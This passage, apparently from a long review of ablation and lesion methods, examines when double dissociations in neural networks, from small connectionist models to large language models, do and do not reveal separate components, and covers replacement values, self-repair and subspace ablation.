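F(module) = rescaled score for digit 1 − rescaled score for digit 2

specialisation = | F(module 1) − F(module 2) | / 2

In an invented example, a probe identifies digit 1 from module 1 with 91 per cent accuracy and digit 2 with 55 per cent. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so F is 0.4. If the scores are reversed for module 2, its F is −0.4 and the network's specialisation is 0.4. With the ablation method, specialisation in effect measures the strength of a double dissociation. It is 1 if silencing each module abolishes identification of a different digit and leaves the other intact, and 0 if silencing either module harms both digits equally.

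With 25 neurons in each module, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, a level that researchers would usually call very modular. It rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5, on all three measures. At a Q of 0.4, a neuron receives connections from all 25 neurons in its own module and, on average, from fewer than three in the other, so a few links per neuron between modules were enough to keep specialisation weak.

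A 2021 version of Béna and Goodman's work, with 100 neurons in each module, gives more exact thresholds. On two of its three measures, specialisation rose only when Q was above 0.49, where a neuron has on average at most one link from the other module, compared with 100 from its own. On the third measure, it began to rise at about 0.4. At 0.35 there was little or no specialisation on any measure. Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so high because the modules need to exchange only one bit, so almost any set of links has spare capacity that can carry information about the digits themselves. A task that required more exchange might have a different threshold.

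### What makes the parts specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the design of the network. When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialise, because recognising one digit revealed a lot about the other. When the modules received letters from two separate sets instead of digits from the same set, they specialised more.

Limited resources also encouraged specialisation. The number of links between the modules had the most effect on specialisation when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing when a module became too small to recognise two digits by itself. Forcing each module's output through a layer of five neurons also increased specialisation.

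Giving each module its own output reduced measured specialisation. The network's answer then came from the more confident module, and training often produced one module that supplied all the answers while the other provided it with context. The answering module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialisation. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is itself a division of labour, which their measures miss. Lesion studies have the same limitation, since they can only reveal a division between tasks that the researcher thought to test.

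Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single pair of digits. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to exchange signals, and it kept dropping when the images were noisy, because the modules kept benefiting from further exchange. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise in it, and the second module switched to its own digit when that digit appeared. A lesion that silences a module from the start cannot show these changes, and a brief lesion could give different results depending on when it was made.

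### Four combinations of structure and lesion result

Lesioned networks provide examples of modules with double dissociations, modules without double dissociations, double dissociations without modules, and neither. In the table, "module" has the anatomical sense.

| | Double dissociation | No clear double dissociation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Béna and Goodman's network with very few links, where silencing each module mainly affects a different digit | The same network with Q just above 0.4, where silencing either module affects both digits to a similar degree |
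| No separate modules | Medler and colleagues' network for logical arguments, with one hidden layer and opposite deficits from units 5 and 6 | Béna and Goodman's network with every possible link (Q = 0), and Bullinaria and Chater's large networks with equally frequent items |

Which of these results count as errors depends on the sense of "module". In the anatomical sense, lesions to the network with Q just above 0.4 fail to reveal two modules that exist. In Coltheart's sense, in which each module does its own share of the work, the same lesions correctly show that the two groups have not divided the digits between them. In the weakest sense, which requires only specialisation, units 5 and 6 are also modules, and the lesions reveal both but lead to the wrong label for one.

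These examples are also relevant to Davies's ratio, which compares the probability of a double dissociation if there are two routes with the probability if there is only one. Most of the simulations concern the probability with one route, but Béna and Goodman's results concern the probability with two. They suggest that this probability can be low even when the parts have few links between them, if the parts don't need to specialise. The absence of a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence against anatomical modules. But their networks were small and had only one kind of task, so the results don't show how often separate brain regions would fail to specialise.

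### The same network under different kinds of damage

All these comparisons used only one way of lesioning each network. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest and colleagues rebuilt two published models and damaged each in several ways.

The first was the hub-and-spoke model of knowledge about objects. It has separate groups of units for names, verbal descriptions and visual features, all connected to a shared group called the hub. Matthew Lambon Ralph and his co-workers had used it to explain why patients with semantic dementia usually lose knowledge of all categories alike, while patients who have had herpes encephalitis, such as JBR, often lose knowledge of living things in particular. They proposed that different kinds of damage cause these different patterns, even when the damage is in the same place. Cutting connections in the model produced the general loss,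 and adding noise to the weights disproportionately impaired its knowledge of animals.

Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 items. The first set came with publicly released software for the model, and they generated the second from a template in the model's original description. The sets were very similar, and in both, animals resembled one another more than artefacts did. After training, Guest and colleagues damaged each network in four ways at many levels of severity and tested whether it could name items from their visual features. For each kind of damage, they plotted naming accuracy against severity and measured the area between the curves for artefacts and animals. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for that area. Positive numbers mean the damage impaired naming of animals more than naming of artefacts, and negative numbers mean the reverse.

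| Damage | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Connections cut | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noise added to weights | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Hub units removed | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| All weights scaled down | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

With the first set, the model behaved as Lambon Ralph's group had reported. With the second, cutting connections impaired artefacts more, and noise still impaired animals more. These are opposite deficits in the same trained networks, from damage spread over the same connections. At severities that leave the same overall accuracy, the two kinds of damage should also form a crossover. The crossover would be small, because the areas correspond to an average gap of only a few percentage points, far less than the gap between JBR's scores. When Guest and colleagues trained networks on 20 versions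 of the second set, these two effects generally held, but the effects of removing units and scaling weights were too variable to have a clear direction.

The two sets gave different results because of a minor property of the training items. Animals had about 42 features each in the first set and 36 in the second, while artefacts had nearly the same number in both. When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in the second set more features, the model behaved as it had with the first. They concluded that having many features and being easily confused with similar items have opposite effects on how well the model's knowledge of animals survives when connections are cut. The model therefore shows the general loss seen in semantic dementia only if the two effects balance, much as Bullinaria's crossover required a balance between frequency and regularity.

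The results also count against the original explanation for the effect of the two kinds of damage. Lambon Ralph's group had suggested that cutting connections dims the network's knowledge and noise distorts it. About half of the weights in the trained networks were negative, so cutting connections removes inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling down every weight comes closer to dimming, and it did not affect the two categories equally. A network with no feedback connections, and therefore no attractors to dim or distort, also responded differently to cut connections and noisy weights.

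### When the method makes no difference

The second model, Botvinick and Plaut's network for routine actions, gave a different result. This network makes coffee or tea one step at a time and tracks its progress with a layer of context units. Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies and damaged them in the four ways already described and in a fifth way, by adding noise to the activity of the context units.

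Every method except scaling produced the same pattern. Errors tended to occur at the boundaries between subtasks, for example after adding the sugar. With mild to moderate damage, the network mostly left out subtasks when making coffee and mostly inserted wrong ones when making tea. This is probably because the two tasks are similar but only coffee takes cream, so a network that slips from coffee into tea omits the cream, and one that slips the other way adds it.

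Scaling down the weights disrupted coffee-making once the factor fell below 0.88, but disrupted tea-making only below 0.49. Between those values, the network failed at coffee but still made tea perfectly. A modeller who used only this method would report a single dissociation between the two tasks. The other four methods disrupted both.

Bullinaria's shortcut is to scale the weights of a small network instead of lesioning a large one. In Guest and colleagues' two models, scaling sometimes gave different results from the other methods, so a modeller has to check the shortcut for each new kind of network.

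A dissociation therefore depends on both the network and the lesion method. The claim that a network loses artefacts before animals is incomplete without a description of the damage and, for the hub-and-spoke model, of the training items. A deficit that appears with several lesion methods, as the errors with coffee and tea mostly did, is better evidence about the network than one that appears with only one.

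Neuropsychologists cannot run this check, because each patient has only the injury that happened to occur and nobody knows which simulated lesion it resembles. Some modellers have assumed that cutting connections corresponds to damage to the brain's white matter, which is mainly nerve fibres, and that adding noise to weights corresponds to damage to the grey matter, where most of the cell bodies are. Guest and colleagues found no support for this assumption in their simulations or in the models they surveyed.

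## Ablating units in present-day networks

Researchers who ablate units in present-day networks, some of which have millions, often draw the same inference neuropsychologists did. When two ablations cause opposite deficits, the researchers conclude that the network has separate components for the two tasks.

### One network trained on many tasks

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 tasks, most common in experiments on laboratory animals. It had 256 recurrent units, which send signals back to one another. Separate input units carried the identity of the task, a signal to wait or respond, and two kinds of stimulus. Some tasks required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. Others required it to choose the stronger of two stimuli, sometimes after a delay.

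For each task, Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied from one stimulus to another, much as Medler and colleagues had done with their hidden units. Units with similar variances across the 20 tasks formed about 15 clusters.

They then ablated each cluster in turn and retested the network on every task. One cluster was specialised for the opposite-direction tasks, and two others were each specialised for decisions about one kind of stimulus. So opposite deficits appeared although nobody had assigned any unit to a task. The two kinds of stimulus reached the network through different input units, which makes the dissociation between those two clusters less surprising. Another cluster served both ordinary decisions and comparisons across a delay, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the clusters correspond to processes that several tasks share.

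*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* supports this reading. Ablating one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In two of those tasks, the ablation disrupted the network's activity during the response but left activity during the stimulus largely unchanged. The cluster helped turn a remembered direction into a response, so calling it the component for delayed tasks would be too broad.

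Whether clusters form depends on the network's design. Yang and colleagues trained 256 versions with different settings and found between 2 and 30 clusters, the lowest and highest numbers their method allowed. The function that converts a unit's input into its activity mattered most. With functions that have no upper limit, more than 80 per cent of the networks had more than five clusters. With functions that level off, such as tanh, about 80 per cent had only two, although these networks had also learned the tasks. The tasks may still be separable in these networks, since Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, dissociated two tasks in tanh networks by ablating directions of activity instead of units.

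Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported a similar division in vision networks in 2022. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and those trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects, according to a summary from MIT. When the researchers trained one network on both, it developed largely separate systems for the two. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't build anything face-ish" into the network. Ablating the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and ablating those that mattered most for objects did the opposite. The early stages remained general, and only the final stages became dedicated to faces.

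### Units for language

Language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Most are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and then a layer of neurons processes each position in the text separately. Each block adds its results to a running list of numbers, which the next block takes as input.

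AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for language units with a localizer, a method from brain imaging that compares activity in two conditions. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the numbers that each block passed on. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block has 131,072 such units. They ranked the units by

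t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activity in the two conditions. A high t means that the unit is reliably more active for sentences.

In ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 0.125 to 1 per cent of units and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. They also ablated equal numbers of random units, drawn three times from the rest of the model. Ablating 0.125 per cent of the units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations for language units and 0.1 for random units. Five models that had correctly continued "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish after losing the top 1 per cent of their units. After losing as many random units, four still continued it correctly and the fifth wrote "lazy lamb" instead of "lazy dog".

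The random ablations show that the chosen units matter more to language than most units do, but not that they matter less to other abilities. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that their models showed no such dissociation, because a model that cannot understand its input cannot do any task given in words.

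A comparison in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) has the same limitation. Ablating key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for random neurons. The figures were 22.3 and 4.9 per cent for nouns, and 59.2 and 4.1 per cent for adjectives. If the key and random sets were the same size, the key neurons were important for their own part of speech. A double dissociation would also require that ablating the verb neurons spares nouns and that ablating the noun neurons spares verbs.

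AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The reasoning localizer compared hard with easy arithmetic. The theory of mind localizer compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Only three of the ten models seemed to have specialised units for reasoning, and only four for theory of mind.

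Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got more discouraging results from a larger test, reported in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used the same two comparisons on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They set 1 per cent of the units to zero and compared the effect of ablating the chosen units with the effects of ablating 15 random draws and the units least active during the task. Ablating the chosen units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units chosen for mathematics did more harm than ablating those chosen for theory of mind.

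The localizer therefore found units that respond differently to two kinds of text, but in these cases the models did not particularly depend on them. A unit can respond to false beliefs without affecting the answer. Medler and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. One of their units encoded a digit, but removing it affected neither rule nor sub-rule more than the other.

### Opposite deficits in large language models

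Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron in the blocks' feed-forward layers, they computed

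attributionᵢ = (originalᵢ − alternativeᵢ) · ∂L/∂zᵢ

The first factor is the difference in the neuron's activity zᵢ between the two questions. The second is how strongly a small change in that activity affects L, the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the questions and the answer depends on that activity. The top 0.1 per cent for each task contained 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

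For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons they had chosen for one task while the model did the other. They ablated each neuron by replacing its activity with the value it would have had on the alternative version of the question. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Own neurons ablated: other tasks in the domain | Own neurons ablated: tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: tasks in this domain |
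|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The intact models were about equally good at language and formal reasoning, so the averages imply a large crossover between those two domains. With the intact model as a third point, the averages also imply a reversed association. Physical reasoning dissociates less cleanly. For social reasoning, the difference between social tasks and the others was not statistically significant in either direction.

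Han and colleagues compared each set of neurons with sets of the same size chosen for other domains, and report no ablation of random neurons. Their comparison tests specificity better than a random one would. Most random neurons have little effect on anything, so ablating almost any important set will do more harm than ablating a random one. But if ablating one set severely impairs arithmetic and spares grammar, and ablating another does the reverse, the two sets must differ in more than general importance.

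Ablating language neurons left reasoning almost intact in Han and colleagues' study but ruined performance on every task in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study. The two groups meant different things by language neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that are more active for sentences than for non-words, and these probably help the model read any sentence. Han and colleagues' neurons make narrow distinctions, such as between "the key is" and "the keys are", and a model can lose those and still follow a question about arithmetic. The studies also used different models, types of unit and replacement values. Both groups named the units after the tasks they used to choose them, much as earlier researchers named components after the tasks that patients failed.

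The same caution applies to the reasoning domains. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last position before the answer, where neurons may help produce a particular kind of answer, such as a number. They checked whether similar wording in the questions could explain their result. When they sorted tasks into four groups by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their questions instead scored at most 0.39. But this check does not cover similarity between the answers. Matching the answers across domains, for example by making every task a choice between the same two letters, would help separate reasoning from producing answers.

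They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The questions alone therefore do not produce the four groups in every model. But GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many ways besides its inability to reason, so this result does not show that the groups depend on the ability to reason.

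Mixture-of-experts models have divisions built in. Each token, a word or part of a word, passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. Each expert is an anatomical module, but Béna and Goodman found with their two modules that separate parts need not divide the work by task. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 model whose designers induced brain-like specialisation across its experts. Ablating those experts can test whether the training worked, but not whether specialisation would have arisen without it.

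### What to put in place of a unit's activity

An ablated unit still needs a value because later units take it as input. Researchers usually set it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input. This choice can determine whether the ablation causes any deficit.

In an invented example, a unit has an activity of 13 on questions whose answer is A and 7 on questions whose answer is B. The next layer subtracts 10 from that activity and adds 2, the contribution from other units. The network answers A if the total is positive. For a question whose answer is A, the results are as follows.

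| Value given to the unit | Unit's contribution | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (no ablation) | 3 | 5 | A |
| 10 (average) | 0 | 2 | A |
| 7 (from a B question) | −3 | −1 | B |
| 0 | −10 | −8 | B |

Replacing the unit's activity with its average removes the information it carries about this question, and the other units are enough for the network to answer correctly. Using the value from a B question instead replaces correct information with false information. Zero is far outside the unit's normal range, so setting the activity to zero puts the next layer into a state that never occurred in training. This would push the network towards B even if the unit's activity were always 10 and carried no information.

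Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a very few activations in language models are enormous and barely change from one input to another. Setting them to zero ruined the model, but setting them to their averages did almost no harm. A researcher who only tried zero would conclude that these units were crucial to every task, although their values carry almost no information about any particular input.

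Units at the output of a transformer block can have negative activity. If Jamaa and colleagues' ranking treated strongly negative values as low, some of the "least active" units could have been far from zero, which might explain why zeroing them did so much harm.

Neither of the other methods guarantees a natural state. If one unit normally rises when another falls, setting both to their averages may create a combination that never occurs. A value taken from another input is natural for the unit, but it may not fit the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input.

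Han and colleagues compared all three methods in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Value from the alternative question | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

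Replacing activations with averages or zeros lowered performance on tasks in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the deficits were still larger in the neurons' own domain. The size of the deficits depended heavily on the method. Giving the physical-reasoning neurons false information lowered performance by 14.9 points, but removing their information lowered it by 1.8. These neurons carry information that affects the answer, but the model can usually answer without them. The traditional inference is about what a task needs, so the smaller numbers are more relevant to it.

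### When later layers compensate

Ablating a unit may reduce performance only slightly even if the unit normally does a lot. Each block in a transformer takes as input the running total left by the blocks before it, so a later component can compensate for the loss of an earlier one, an effect called self-repair.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three of the model's 144 attention heads were mainly responsible for copying the name "Mary" to the end. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that whole attention layers can compensate for one another in a larger model, a phenomenon they called the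 Hydra effect. It also occurred in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and might have prepared a network for missing parts.

Self-repair resembles Chater's example of a person with an injured right hand who picks fruit with the left. Unlike a patient's recovery, it needs no further learning and happens while the network processes a single sentence.

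Compensation by later components can also create a double dissociation. Suppose that components X and Y both contribute to tasks 1 and 2, and each task needs both contributions. One later component can replace X's contribution, but only on task 1, and another can replace Y's, but only on task 2. Ablating X then impairs only task 2, and ablating Y impairs only task 1. A researcher would infer that X serves task 2 and Y serves task 1, although both components serve both tasks in the intact network.

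One way to detect this compensation is to ablate X while holding all later components at the values they had in the intact network. If task 1 now fails too, a later component had been compensating. Another way is to ablate X and the suspected backup together. A drawback of the first method is that later components no longer respond to their inputs, which also never happened in training.

### Controls for the older explanations

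Several explanations from the debate over small networks still apply to large ones, and ablation adds two more. Each has a control that can test it.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| One task is harder | Compare with random ablations large enough to cause the same overall loss |
| Both tasks depend on one resource | Look for a crossover, then add the intact network to test for a reversed association |
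| Researchers selected extreme cases | Choose units on some items, test on others, and report every ablation |
| The units matter to everything | Ablate sets of equal size chosen for other tasks |
| A few units matter greatly | Split the chosen set at random and ablate each part |
| The replacement value causes the deficit | Repeat with averages, zeros and values from other inputs |
| Later layers hide or create the deficit | Hold later components at their intact values |

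Differences in task difficulty are most troublesome when a study shows only a single dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected that ablating a specialised reasoning network would impair hard mathematics problems more than easy ones. General damage should often do the same, just as Lashley's rats lost the ability to run the complex maze before the simple one. The study's random ablations only partly rule out this explanation, because they did less harm overall. If random damage that caused the same total loss also affected mainly the hard problems, the pattern would no longer be evidence of specialised reasoning units.

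Han and colleagues reduced this problem by using tasks of similar difficulty, with average accuracy between 81 and 85 per cent in each domain. Bullinaria's work on the totals behind correct answers showed that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal resistance to damage. Even so, neither difficulty nor a single shared resource can produce the crossover between language and formal reasoning.

Two domains could still share two components, each more important to one domain than to the other. In Qwen2.5-32B, the harm to other domains grew quickly as Han and colleagues ablated more neurons. Ablating 0.05 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points in the targeted domain and 1.2 points outside it. Ablating 5 per cent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most important neurons are therefore quite specific to one domain, but the domains also depend on many of the same less important neurons.

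Selecting extreme cases is easier in a large network than in a clinic, because the network has so many units to choose from. If none of 131,072 units really distinguished two kinds of story, but each had a 1 per cent chance of crossing a threshold, about 1,311 would still cross it, as many as a researcher selects when ablating the top 1 per cent. The risk of selecting units that only appear to distinguish the two kinds is greater with ten stories of each kind than with 240 sentences, since a few odd stories can make many units look selective at once.

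Testing on new material removes much of this risk. Yang and colleagues chose clusters by activity, not by the deficits that ablation caused. Han and colleagues chose neurons on one task, tested them on others and averaged over every pair, so their main result does not depend on a few striking pairs. Their free-text example is closer to a single-case study. They asked Qwen2.5-32B about a rubber band left in a hot car. With language neurons ablated, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right, and with physical-reasoning neurons ablated, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. The example set 5 per cent of neurons to zero, a much larger ablation than in the main experiment, and one question is weak evidence of how often the contrast occurs.

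The number of random draws also matters. If the chosen units are no different from random ones, they still have a one in four chance of doing more harm than all three random sets, and a one in 16 chance of doing more harm than all 15. Three draws are too few to judge a single model, but can be enough when the same result recurs in ten models, because the chance of that happening in ten independent tests is about one in a million.

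Even a model with billions of weights can depend heavily on a few units, as the enormous activities found by Sun and colleagues show. Bullinaria's contribution ratio compares one unit's contribution with the total. The whole effect of ablating a set of 2,000 neurons might come from five of them. To check, a researcher can split the set into ten random parts and ablate each one separately. If every part causes a smaller version of the same deficit, the specialisation is spread over many neurons. If only one or two parts have any effect, the result depends on a few units, and the researcher should examine those before naming a component.

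## Ablating directions instead of units

Ablating units can separate two functions only if the network keeps them in different units. But a network can also carry both functions in the same units, using a different combination of the units' activities for each. Ablating any one of these units then harms both functions, and a researcher who ablates only units will conclude that the network does not separate them.

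### Two functions in two units

Suppose that a layer has two units and carries two quantities, a for task 1 and b for task 2:

h₁ = (a + b) / √2

h₂ = (a − b) / √2

Later units can recover both quantities with weighted sums:

a = (h₁ + h₂) / √2

b = (h₁ − h₂) / √2

On a graph with h₁ on one axis and h₂ on the other, the layer's activity is a point. Its position along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is a, and its position along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, is b. To ablate a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the activity that lies along it. Ablating (1, 1)/√2 leaves h₁ = b/√2 and h₂ = −b/√2. The table shows what later units recover after each ablation when a is 3 and b is 1.

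| Ablation | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 1 set to zero | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 set to zero | 2 | 2 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 removed | 0 | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 removed | 3 | 0 |

Zeroing either unit corrupts a and b equally, so ablating units produces no dissociation. Removing one diagonal direction deletes a and leaves b intact, and removing the other does the reverse, which is a perfect double dissociation.

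### Searching for the directions

In a trained network nobody knows the right directions in advance. Saha and colleagues look for them by multiplying the layer's activity h by a square matrix Q:

z = Q · h = [block A, block B, remainder]

Block A should contain what task A needs, block B what task B needs, and the remainder everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in the original activity. Saha and colleagues use three families of matrix, each of which includes the one before:

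- Permutations only reorder the units, so they can succeed only if the tasks use different units.
- Orthogonal matrices rotate the axes but keep them at right angles, which is enough for the two-unit example.
- Invertible matrices can also stretch and skew the axes. Saha and colleagues limit the condition number, the ratio of the greatest stretch to the smallest.

The third family is useful when the two tasks' directions are not at right angles. Suppose that a lies along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1)/√2, so that h₁ = a + b/√2 and h₂ = b/√2. A rotation that puts one axis along (1, 0) must put the other along (0, 1), and removing that second axis sets h₂ to zero but leaves b/√2 mixed with a in h₁. With skewed axes, where a = h₁ − h₂ and b = √2 · h₂, a researcher can remove either quantity without changing the other.

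For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and record its activity during both tasks. They then train Q together with two linear readouts, one of which has to produce the answers to task A from block A alone, and the other the answers to task B from block B alone. They minimise

loss = error on task A + error on task B + λ · penalty

where the penalty helps to keep Q within its family. This loss does not require block A to be useless for task B. Selection for separation comes from another step. At intervals during training, Saha and colleagues estimate how selectively the two subspaces affect the tasks, and at the end they keep the version of Q with the best estimate.

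They then run the network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step they transform the activity, set one block to zero, transform the result back and let the network continue:

new h = Q⁻¹ · M · Q · h

Here M is the matrix that zeroes the block. A single ablation might not be enough, because the recurrent connections could restore the missing activity at the next step.

### An index of double dissociation

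Saha and colleagues summarise the four resulting drops in accuracy in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(own drop₁, own drop₂) − max(side drop₁, side drop₂), 0 )

A task's own drop is how much its accuracy falls when its own subspace is ablated, and its side drop is how much its accuracy falls when the other task's subspace is ablated. The index therefore compares the smaller of the two intended effects (the own drops) with the larger of the two unintended effects (the side drops).

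For example, ten of their networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicated which to report. When intact, they were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8 per cent for motion and 83.6 per cent for colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8 per cent for colour and 84.6 per cent for motion. The own drops are 0.364 and 0.314, the side drops are 0.026 and 0.036, and the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Since guessing would be right half the time, even a perfect separation would give an index of only about 0.37.

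A positive index always means a crossover, because each ablation must leave the network better at one of the tasks than the other ablation does. It therefore rules out a single resource that helps both tasks. A crossover can also occur when the index is zero. If one ablation lowers the two task scores by 50 and 30 points and the other lowers them by 45 and 40, the scores cross over, but the index is zero because the second ablation's side drop of 45 exceeds its own drop of 40.

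### Two tasks with no shared computation

Saha and colleagues also trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had used. They chose two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh, which gives activities between −1 and 1, and others used softplus, which gives positive activities with no upper limit. Both kinds learned every task to more than 95 per cent accuracy.

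| What the researchers ablated | Index with tanh | Index with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by their variance in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Units chosen by the best permutation | 0.08 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Subspaces found by a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Saha and colleagues counted a response as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would be right 20 per cent of the time. A perfect separation would therefore give an index of 0.75 to 0.8. In the softplus networks, ablating subspaces gives an index close to this, and ablating units gives one a little lower. In the tanh networks, ablating units reveals almost no separation, while ablating subspaces reveals a substantial but incomplete one.

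The result supports a suggestion that Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo had made in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They found that tanh networks contain much the same clusters as other networks, but "simply not aligned to unit axes". In their explanation, computations that could interfere with each other need directions at right angles. Two patterns of activity, x and y, are at right angles when

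Σᵢ xᵢ · yᵢ = 0

If activity is never negative, no term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if no unit is active in both patterns. Each computation then needs its own units. With tanh, positive and negative terms can cancel, as they do for the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Softplus activity never reaches zero, so the argument holds only approximately for softplus.

On this account, clusters form when activity cannot be negative, whether or not it has an upper limit. Driscoll and colleagues also tried a version of tanh that levels off but cannot go below zero, and networks with non-negative activation functions had the clustered pattern.

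The tanh networks may differ from the others in more than the orientation of their axes. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compares several activation functions on two simple tasks. With two functions that never give negative activity, weak inputs barely moved the network's state and strong inputs moved it far, whereas with tanh the two distances were more similar. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so these tanh networks cannot be rotated copies of the others.

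### Neighbours instead of ablations

Saha and colleagues applied the same three families to vision and language models without ablating anything. In vision models, they tried to separate the content of a picture from its style. They rendered 800 photographs in 800 painting styles and trained Q to place versions of the same photograph close together in one subspace and pictures in the same style close together in the other. They then checked which of 10,000 new pictures were nearest neighbours in each subspace.

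In the vision model Swin-Base, with a general linear map, a picture's neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. Its neighbours in the content subspace were 5.3 times as likely to share its content as those in the style subspace. A rotation gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, and a permutation gave 1.1 and 1.0, or almost no separation. Most of the other vision models showed a similar progression, but the ResNets, an older family, separated style poorly in every case.

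Saha and colleagues tried to separate grammar from meaning in language models. They paired sentences with paraphrases, and with sentences that had the same structure but different words. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, they used the general linear map to find a grammar subspace and a meaning subspace. Nearest neighbours matched in grammar 94 per cent less often in the meaning subspace than in the grammar subspace, and they matched in meaning 66 per cent less often in the grammar subspace than in the meaning subspace. With a permutation, the differences were only 33 and 16 per cent.

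These results show that the models contain the two kinds of information in separable form, but they don't show that the models depend on that separation. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, which accounted for 77 per cent of its variance, and a similar direction for colour, which accounted for 76 per cent. Ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For vision models, they propose the missing test of dependence, which is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

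### What the search could produce by itself

If the separation holds on new trials, Q is not merely overfit to the training trials. But a flexible enough search might find a separation in almost any activity, so this result does not show that the subspaces reflect something about the network.

Saha and colleagues tested this possibility on the ten motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps. New maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels of the pictures also removed the separation in Swin-Base.

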